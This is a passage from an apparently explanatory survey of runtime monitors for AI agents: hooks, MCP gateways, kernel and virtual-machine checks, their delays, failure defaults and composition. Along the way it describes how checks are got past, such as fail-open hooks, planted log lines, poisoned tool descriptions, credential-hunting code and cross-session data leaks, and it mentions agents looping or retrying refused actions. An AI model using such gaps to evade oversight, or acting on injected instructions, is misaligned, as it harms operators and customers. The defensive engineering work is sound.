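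| *Cartograph*, MCP gateway | Whole call against a direct call, ten trials | 5 ms per tool call |
| *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* | File copy through MCP, median | 0.26 to 0.31 ms |
| ActPlane, kernel, 32 rules | Single system calls, median | 6.3 µs to open a file, 1.4 µs to connect, 67 µs to start a program |
| ActPlane, kernel, 32 rules | Replay of an agent's tool actions | 1.9% |
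| ActPlane, kernel | Compiling the Linux kernel | 6.5% at 32 rules, up to 8.4% at 100 |
| Kairos, virtual machine boundary | Operations on 4 KB files, mean | 1.9 ms per operation |
| Kairos, virtual machine boundary | 50 permitted network requests, mean | 1.15 ms per request |

Sistla and colleagues give no overhead figure for Tether, which traces each shell command in a disposable layer. They say that strace, their tracing tool, slowed their experiments, and they suggest replacing it with a faster tracer based on eBPF.

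A monitor's position explains little of the variation in delay in this table. The slowest check per event is a hook that the harness calls, and some of the fastest run in the kernel. *GatewayBench* (2026) also found wide differences among several MCP gateways, with whole tool calls averaging from about 0.1 to 5.4 seconds. The slowest gateway took so long because it returned long lists of servers and tools whenever the agent looked for one.

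Most of these tests ran on one machine with little load. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026), which describes another MCP proxy, warns that delay in production also depends on the policy store, network trips and the number of simultaneous requests.

### Checks that call a language model

A check that calls a language model usually takes much longer than one that applies fixed rules. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared both kinds on agents that control simulated robots. A purely rule-based guard added almost no delay per task. Guards that made one call to a small specialised model added 0.12 to 0.6 seconds, and a guard that reasoned about every low-level action added 22.81 seconds.

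The delay from model-based guards for tool calls varies almost as much. The guard in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) takes 26.8 ms per call on an H100 data-centre processor, less than a third of the time that CATP's hooks add without any model. *StepGuard* (2026) reports about 600 ms per call. AgentDojo tasks averaged 4.22 calls each, so its guard took 2.53 seconds per task, or 7.24% of the task's total time.

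*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a slower guard, which took 1.57 seconds per step, while the agent's own model, GPT-5.5, took 3.75 seconds. Llama Guard, a smaller safety classifier, took 0.15 seconds on the same hardware but returned only a verdict. The slower guard also gave a reason and, where necessary, a question for the user.

An operator can reduce this delay by calling the model only for unclear cases, as Kairos does. Its model increased the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) by 17.7% in runs without an attack and by 33.6% in runs under attack. Hempel and colleagues don't report how long these calls took.

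### Counting the events

If a monitor checks events one at a time, the total delay D is the number of events n multiplied by the time c for each check:

D = n × c

Suppose a coding agent makes 100 tool calls in a session. With one call per turn, the model alone takes 3 to 17 minutes. The agent also installs packages and builds a project, which causes 50,000 file operations in the project folder. The table applies a round figure of 20 ms and some of the measured delays to this session.

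| Check | Events | Time per event | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook or gateway with an assumed 20 ms check | 100 tool calls | 20 ms | 2 seconds |
| Hook that also writes records to disk | 100 tool calls | 85 ms | 8.5 seconds |
| Language model that explains its verdict | 100 tool calls | 1.57 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Kernel monitor, treating every operation as opening a file | 50,000 file operations | 6.3 µs | 0.3 seconds |
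| Virtual machine boundary | 50,000 file operations | 1.9 ms | 95 seconds |

The check at the virtual machine boundary is about ten times faster than the 20 ms check, but it adds nearly fifty times as much delay because it runs 500 times as often. It adds more delay than the 20 ms check whenever a tool call causes more than about ten file operations. The number of events therefore matters more than whether the check crosses a process boundary. The time per event also matters, since the kernel monitor handles the same 50,000 operations in a third of a second.

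The 95 seconds is a rough estimate. A build that works on many files at once would overlap some of the delays. Kairos mediates access to the project folder but not to the virtual machine's own disk, so reading a compiler or a system library doesn't add to the delay. An operator could probably save time by building in a temporary folder inside the virtual machine and copying only the result into the project.

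The shop's support agent might make five or ten tool calls for each customer. Even at 85 ms each, the checks would add less than a second, so the shop can choose a placement on other grounds.

### Logs that make requests queue

When many agents share a monitor, the average delay can hide long waits. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe this problem in their own control plane, a central service that authorises agents' actions. The service signs a record of every decision and links it to the previous record, as OATS does for its hook, so it must finish each record before it can finish the next.

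If signing takes 10 ms and twenty agents ask for a decision at the same moment, the first waits 10 ms and the last waits 200 ms, even though the policy check itself may take well under a millisecond. These numbers are hypothetical because Oswal and Cadeddu publish no measurements, but their design makes agents queue. A log for a single agent, such as the OATS ledger, causes much less queueing.

Oswal and Cadeddu suggest storing the decision durably, answering the agent, and then signing the record within a fixed time limit. This shortens the wait, but someone who gains access to the database could alter a record before it is signed. They therefore treat the change as a security decision as well as a performance improvement.

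Audit records also take up memory. After 1,000 workflows, HCP held 10,003 audit entries, and its memory use had grown by 7.7 MB. At that rate, a million workflows would need about 7.7 GB. The prototype has no way to export or delete old entries, so a busy gateway built like this would eventually run out of memory.

### When the monitor gives no answer

The alternative to failing closed is failing open, which lets actions through unchecked while the monitor is unavailable. The choice matters more with a central gateway. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) recommends a gateway as a single enforcement point. This makes rules easier to manage, but the gateway is also a single point of failure. A gateway that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and during that time every agent behind it is either stopped or unchecked.

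Oswal and Cadeddu favour failing closed, because a monitor that fails open keeps its guarantees only while nothing is wrong. They accept that an outage in their service then becomes an outage in every agent it governs, so the service has to be as reliable as the most critical of those agents. Agents can make an outage worse, because they often retry a refused action.

Failing open also gives an attacker a reason to overload or crash the monitor. But a shop might reasonably let its agent look up opening hours during an outage while holding all refunds. Under Rule B, if the agent reads customers.csv during an outage and the read isn't recorded, the monitor will allow emails once it is working again. Reads of that file must therefore fail closed too, or the monitor must block all sending in any session that was open during the outage.

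What happens when a monitor fails also depends on how it is connected. If a harness requests a verdict and gets none, its code determines what happens next. In Kairos, the project's files and network traffic must pass through the monitor's processes, so if those processes stop, the agent should lose access to both. But Hempel and colleagues leave availability out of their threat model and report no test of such a crash.

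A timeout can also affect a monitor's score. Sistla and colleagues counted a trajectory as allowed if Tether's sandbox timed out. This happened in only one attack trajectory, after Tether had already blocked it, so the rule didn't affect the perfect detection score.

### What current harnesses do when a hook fails

According to Agentic Software Engineering, an online guide, hooks in popular coding agents generally fail open when there is an error, a network problem or a timeout. The details depend on the product and the kind of hook.

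In Claude Code, a script can block a tool call by ending with exit code 2, a number that reports its result to the harness. Any other error code lets execution continue, according to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, so a script that crashes usually doesn't block the call. A hook that sends a request to a policy server at a web address also lets the call go ahead if the server is unreachable, returns an error or takes too long, according to armadillo's *claude code hooks*, a third-party guide from March 2026. The guide gives a default time limit of 600 seconds, so a server that hangs could delay a call for ten minutes without stopping it.

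The agent can't edit rules on a remote server, but those rules have no effect if the harness continues without the server's answer, which weakens the case for moving decisions there. Newer versions of Claude Code let an operator set some types of hook to block the tool call if the hook fails. For hard limits, Anthropic recommends its permission system instead of a hook's command filter, because the filter is only best-effort.

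| Check | Failure | Default result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, script | Error code other than 2 | Action continues |
| Claude Code, web request | Error, lost connection or timeout | Action continues |
| Claude Code, MCP tool used as a hook | Tool reports an error or its server is not connected | Action continues |
| Claude Code, MCP tool used as a hook before a tool call | Harness can't read the tool's answer | Harness refuses the call |
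| Cursor, script | Crash, timeout or invalid output | Action continues |
| Kairos, language model | Failed call or unreadable answer | Monitor refuses the effect |

The code editor Cursor has a setting that blocks an action when its hook fails. The setting is off by default, but Cursor's documentation recommends turning it on for security-critical checks on MCP calls. In the Cursor forum thread *beforeShellExecution hook*, a user reported that a command ran because the hook's refusal was badly formatted. The reply confirmed the problem and called failing open "the wrong default" for security hooks.

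Turning the setting on doesn't cover every failure. Another thread, *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, describes a case in which Cursor on Windows added an invisible character to the hook's input. The user's script couldn't read the input, and its error handling returned "allow". Cursor received a valid answer, so the hook seemed to be working. The script therefore has to fail closed as well.

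A third thread, *Agent Shell hard-locks*, shows the drawback of the safer choice. A user had set a hook to fail closed, but a fault in the editor sometimes kept all hooks from starting. The agent then couldn't run any shell commands, though the problem often cleared up after a few minutes.

Research systems don't always share the products' default. The monitor in *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks tool calls against a policy written in Lean and fails closed. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the monitor and none with it. Their task success didn't change significantly when the monitor explained its refusals. This suggests that strict checks need not greatly reduce task success, but it is weak evidence about what happens during an outage.

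A monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that one of their components, meant to verify records, verified none for fifty days while its status showed as ready. The status was based on the absence of errors, and the component produced none because it was disconnected. An operator can guard against this by regularly sending a harmless test action that the monitor should refuse.

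### When checks inside the process are enough

Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which is developing the control plane they describe, so they have an interest in recommending outside monitors. They nevertheless say that guardrails inside the agent's process are simpler, faster and sufficient if three conditions hold:

- The agent's set of actions is small and fixed, and somebody can list it in advance.
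- The agent runs in a single trust domain and doesn't deal with outside parties.
- Nobody outside the organisation will ever need proof of what the agent did.

Their argument rests mainly on overhead. Besides the delay and the outages, their design needs an extra container beside every agent to manage the agent's identity. A governed agent also takes several times as much code as an ungoverned one, though most of that code can be reused for later agents. The timing figures suggest that speed is the weakest of their three reasons, since a few milliseconds per tool call rarely matter. Avoiding another service that can fail is a better reason.

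The first condition provides most of the security, as long as none of the listed actions runs arbitrary code. The third condition is about evidence, because a company can't easily convince an outsider with a log the company could have rewritten, however well its monitor worked.

An agent that reads the shop's stock levels and writes a daily summary for the staff would probably meet all three conditions. The support agent meets the first, because its tools are few and fixed, but it reads what customers write. If a customer disputed a refund, the shop would also need a record that the customer or a bank could trust. A hook might still be enough to enforce the $500 limit, but the shop would have a good reason to keep its refund records somewhere else.

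## How do inside and outside monitors work together?

The shop can check the same action in the harness, at the gateway and in the kernel. As Schneider and colleagues showed, monitors that can only halt a program enforce all their rules together. If Γ₁ and Γ₂ are the executions that two of them allow, running both allows

Γ₁ ∩ Γ₂

An action goes ahead only if every monitor on its path allows it. The order of the checks doesn't matter, and adding a monitor can't weaken a rule that another one enforces. But an added monitor can wrongly block more legitimate tasks. If three monitors each wrongly stop 3% of legitimate tasks, and never the same ones, 9% of legitimate tasks fail. A monitor can also check only the actions that pass through it, so a hook adds no protection against an upload made from inside a script.

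### When a monitor changes the action

Some monitors rewrite an action instead of stopping it, so the order in which the components run matters. Suppose the gateway allows a refund of $480 under Rule A, and a later component adds $30 for shipping. The customer gets $510, although the gateway worked correctly. If the shipping had been added first, the gateway would have blocked the refund.

Monitors that add actions can also interfere with each other. *Verifying Policy Enforcers* (2017) gives an example in which two monitors respond to the same event, one by inserting a "stop" action and the other by inserting "release". The policies are satisfied only if "stop" comes first. Holding an action causes a related problem. If a hook records an email as sent, but Kairos holds the email and later discards it, the hook's record is wrong.

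*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs two checks on each tool call and can rewrite the call. The first check traces where the call's data came from. If untrusted or secret data could reach an unsafe effect, the monitor looks for the least disruptive way to cut the path, such as changing an argument or blocking the call. The second check compares the call's effects with the authority that the user's request gave the agent.

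Each check can undo the other. Changing an argument to cut a path may give the call an effect that the user never authorised, and restoring a blocked call because the user authorised it reopens the path. Li and colleagues therefore define a strict version of PACE, which checks a rewritten call again and never restores a blocked one. But their published scores come from a looser version, which restores some blocked calls and applies certain repairs without checking the result again, so the strict version's guarantees don't generally apply to it.

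A test of the separate parts suggests why they loosened it. These are the results for a subset of AgentDojo with a Qwen model:

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Data paths only | 0% | 13.6% |
| Effects only | 0% | 64.6% |
| Both, with blocked calls restored if the effects are authorised | 0% | 65.2% |

If both checks had been required to approve each call, every call the path check blocked would have stayed blocked, and task completion would probably have stayed near 13.6%. Restoring blocked calls avoided that loss, but the combination then did hardly better than the effect check alone. The study also provides little evidence about rewriting calls. On AgentDyn, PACE proposed a cut for 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls but never carried out a rewrite that still let the call run.

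### AgentKernel's two phases

Instead of checking the same call twice, one monitor can write the rules for the next. AgentKernel, by Zou and colleagues, who object to policy engines that share a process with the agent, works this way. If the shop's agent called a tool that runs the weekly sales script, AgentKernel would take these steps:

1. Fixed rules compare the call with the agent's permissions and with the tool's manifest, a declaration of the files, network access and programs that the tool needs.
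2. If the rules can't settle the case, a language model judges whether the call fits the user's goal. It may ask a person.
3. The check produces an allowlist of file paths and network addresses for this one call.
4. A privileged program loads the allowlist into the kernel before the tool starts. Every process that the tool starts inherits it.

Let M be the manifest of tool call t, and S the most that the agent may ever do. Zou and colleagues claim that every system call by t and its descendants falls within

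Allow(t) = SemanticEval(t, S, M, taint)

where taint stands for labels on data from untrusted or sensitive sources. If this holds, a script can't do more than the first check expected, which a hook alone can't guarantee.

The allowlist can still be wrong even if the claim holds. If the sales script's manifest names both customers.csv and the analytics service, and the first check accepts it, the kernel will let the script read the file and upload the data. Zou and colleagues leave open how to compare a manifest with what the tool actually does. A manifest for a general shell would have to cover almost everything.

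An allowlist also has no order, so it can't express "no sending after reading". The shop could get around this by having the first check grant each call access to either customers.csv or outside addresses, but never both. That would enforce Rule B within one call. To enforce it across calls, the first check would also need the taint labels to identify the summary file as containing customer data. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels can make an allowlist too permissive.

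AgentKernel combines permissions by intersection, so a careless operator can't exceed the limit that the developer set. But Zou and colleagues apply the same rule to skills that an agent combines in one workflow. Taken literally, the rule means that a skill that only reads files and a skill that only uses the network would form a workflow that can do neither. Developers might respond by writing broader manifests, which would weaken the protection.

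It is also unclear whether the kernel phase stops a forbidden system call before it runs. Zou and colleagues write that no process can make such a call, but also that the privileged program pauses processes that violate the allowlist. If the pause comes after the call, the data may already have left. They also haven't measured how much delay the kernel phase adds.

### Layers that cover for each other

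In AgentKernel, a mistake in the first check carries over to the second. An operator can instead have several layers enforce the same limit separately, so that one still works if another fails. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) presents such a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, which runs software in containers across many machines.

The design assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. The agent has no direct route to the cluster's control interface. It can reach only a name server, the gateway and its language model, while tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials for changing the cluster. Code that the agent writes runs in a disposable sandbox with no network access. Podala Narasimha works through four failures:

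| What goes wrong | Layer that should stop it | What remains if that layer fails |
|---|---|---|
| A planted log line leads the agent to shut down the checkout service | Gateway refuses to set the number of running copies to zero | The cluster's own admission check refuses the change |
| A tool server adds a request for a secret to its tool description | Gateway detects that the description has changed | No tool returns secrets, and the server can't reach unapproved hosts |
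| Generated code looks for credentials and attacks the kernel | Sandbox contains no credentials and adds a second kernel boundary | The code can't send anything out |
| The agent keeps restarting a service that isn't at fault | A cap on changes to each object stops the loop | Gateway limits the rate of restarts |

The fourth case needs no attacker, and Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice.

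The examples here are illustrations, not test results. How much a second layer helps depends on whether the two layers fail independently. Suppose each layer misses one attack in ten. If the misses are independent, one attack in a hundred gets past both. If the same person wrote both rules with the same mistake, one in ten may get past both.

An operator who copied only Podala Narasimha's sample admission policy would lose the second layer in the checkout example, and everything would seem to work until the gateway failed. The sample applies only to accounts in the agents' own section of the cluster, but in the full design a tool server makes the change, using its own account in a different section. The description of the full design does call for the policy to cover tool accounts too. To find such gaps, an operator can turn off one layer in a test cluster and try the forbidden action.

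### Which monitor keeps the history

If a rule depends on the agent's earlier actions, the designer also has to choose which monitor records them. Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for every refund after the third in a session. The harness has the fullest record of the agent's tool calls, but code that takes over the harness can change that record. The gateway is a better place to count refunds, provided that only the gateway holds the refund service's credentials.

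The kernel is the better place to keep the record for Rule B because it observes both the read and the connection. In general, the record belongs with a monitor that observes every event the rule mentions and that the agent can't alter. Some rules have no such monitor. For example, if the shop banned refunds after a read of customers.csv, the kernel would have to report the read to the gateway, and someone would have to match kernel processes with gateway sessions. AgentKernel's design allows this matching by giving each concurrent task its own token and tying that token to a separate process tree.

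### Approvals that a later monitor wastes

Suppose a manager approves a fourth refund. The hook marks the approval as used, but the gateway then refuses the call because a login has expired. The customer has no refund and the approval is gone. Agenra accepts such losses. If the hook waited until after the refund to mark the approval as used, the approval wouldn't be lost, but two parallel calls could both use it.

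Within a single Java program, *Composing Security Policies with Polymer* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2005) uses one kind of method to suggest what to do with an action and another to update the policy's state as the program follows the suggestion. Asking for a verdict therefore doesn't have to change the policy's state.

Monitors on different machines need a more careful procedure, because a message can get lost between them. Li and colleagues specify one for PACE, though they left it out of the version they tested. Adapted to the shop, it would work roughly like this:

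1. The gateway reserves the approval, so no other call can use it.
2. It writes to permanent storage that it is about to send the refund, and only then sends it.
3. If the refund service confirms the refund, the gateway marks the approval as used.
4. If the gateway crashes and the log has no record of sending, the refund never left, so the gateway can cancel the reservation.
5. If the log has a record of sending but no reply, the outcome is unknown. The gateway keeps the reservation until it has checked with the refund service. Any retry carries the same request identifier, so that the service can recognise a duplicate.

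The last step works only if the refund service supports such identifiers. PACE's procedure also allows just one reservation at a time, so parallel agents would have to queue.

The approval should cover one exact call. Podala Narasimha and Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, tie it to a digest of the action and its arguments. If a component rewrites the call after the manager approves it, for example by changing the amount, the digest no longer matches, and a monitor that checks the final call will refuse it.

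### A signed envelope for sub-agents

Muruaga also proposes a way for sub-agents to share limits. At the start of a session, trusted infrastructure creates an authorisation envelope, a signed record of what the agent may do. It lists permitted resources R, action types A, classes of data D and forbidden combinations of actions X, along with several budgets. The gateway holds the envelope and the session's history. When an agent delegates work, the gateway combines the parent's scope S₁ with the scope for the sub-agent's role, S₂:

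S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

A sub-agent inherits all of its parent's prohibitions and can be given more, but it can't get any permission its parent lacks. It also inherits the amount its parent has already spent, so delegating doesn't restore a used-up budget. Muruaga proves that a sub-agent can never reach more than its parent could.

This proof follows a single chain from parent to child, so it doesn't by itself limit what two sub-agents do together. Suppose the shop's agent has issued one of the three refunds it is allowed, then starts two sub-agents that each inherit a count of one. If the gateway counts each sub-agent's refunds separately, each can issue two more, for a total of five. The gateway therefore has to keep one count for the whole session and update it before each refund. Muruaga requires the same one-at-a-time handling for forbidden combinations, because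 otherwise one sub-agent could read a file while another gets permission to send.

Muruaga tested the envelope by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into each run, as if the model were fully compromised. Across 609 pairings of a task and an attack from AgentDojo, no attempt to send data out succeeded. The success rate of attacks that manipulated records, such as calendar entries and scheduled payments, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. In separate runs on legitimate tasks, the completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approvals and by 13.9 points without them.

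The protection depends heavily on the list X. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the complete list stopped all 544 data-stealing attacks, but with one pair missing, 39.9% succeeded. The envelope also restricts types of action, not their arguments, so it would either allow both a $480 refund and a $620 one or block both. The shop would still need a separate policy for Rule A.

Parallel sessions remain a problem because Muruaga's gateway keeps a separate history for each session, so an attacker can read data in one and send it in another. The shop can avoid this for refunds by having the refund service count them per customer or per order instead of per session. To protect customer data, the labels have to stay with the files after a session ends.

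### Rules A and B in their final places

Suppose the shop has given its agent a shell and now uses all three positions. The gateway enforces Rule A and holds the only working credentials for refunds. A kernel monitor enforces Rule B with labels, as ActPlane does. The harness passes on the user's request and shows the agent the reason for each refusal.

Customer data could still leak through the email tool under this arrangement. The tool is behind the gateway, on the shop's own network, so the kernel allows a labelled process to connect to it, and the gateway could then forward the data to an outside address. The shop can prevent this by putting tools that send data out behind a separate gateway address, which the kernel blocks for labelled processes. Those processes can still reach the refund tool at the other address. The kernel monitor also has to cover connections that are already open,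 as ContractWarden does.

Because the agent learns why a tool call was refused, it can save the sales summary for the staff instead of uploading it, and pass a demand for $620 to a staff member.

### When the harness supplies false context

An attacker who controls the harness can send false information to the other monitors. The damage depends on whether those monitors rely on it.

| What the harness falsely reports | What happens |
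|---|---|
| The agent hasn't read customers.csv | Rule B holds, because the kernel recorded the read itself |
| The refund is for $480, when the call is for $620 | Rule A holds, because the gateway reads the amount in the call |
| The customer asked for this refund | The gateway may allow an unwanted refund under $500 |
| The script needs both customers.csv and the analytics service | In a design like AgentKernel, the kernel may enforce an allowlist that lets the data out |
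| The approved refund is for a damaged parcel | A manager may approve the exact call for a false reason |

The shop can limit the damage by using context only to narrow what the agent may do. Let B be the actions that the fixed rules allow, and N(c) the actions that seem appropriate given context c from the harness. If the monitors allow only

B ∩ N(c)

then no value of c can get an action past the fixed rules. False context can still cause a wrongful refusal, or let through an action that true context would have stopped, but the refund stays under $500 and the customer file stays inside the shop. If the shop wants to permit an exception, such as a refund of $700, the permission has to reach the gateway in a form that the harness can't forge, such as a manager's signed approval of that exact call.
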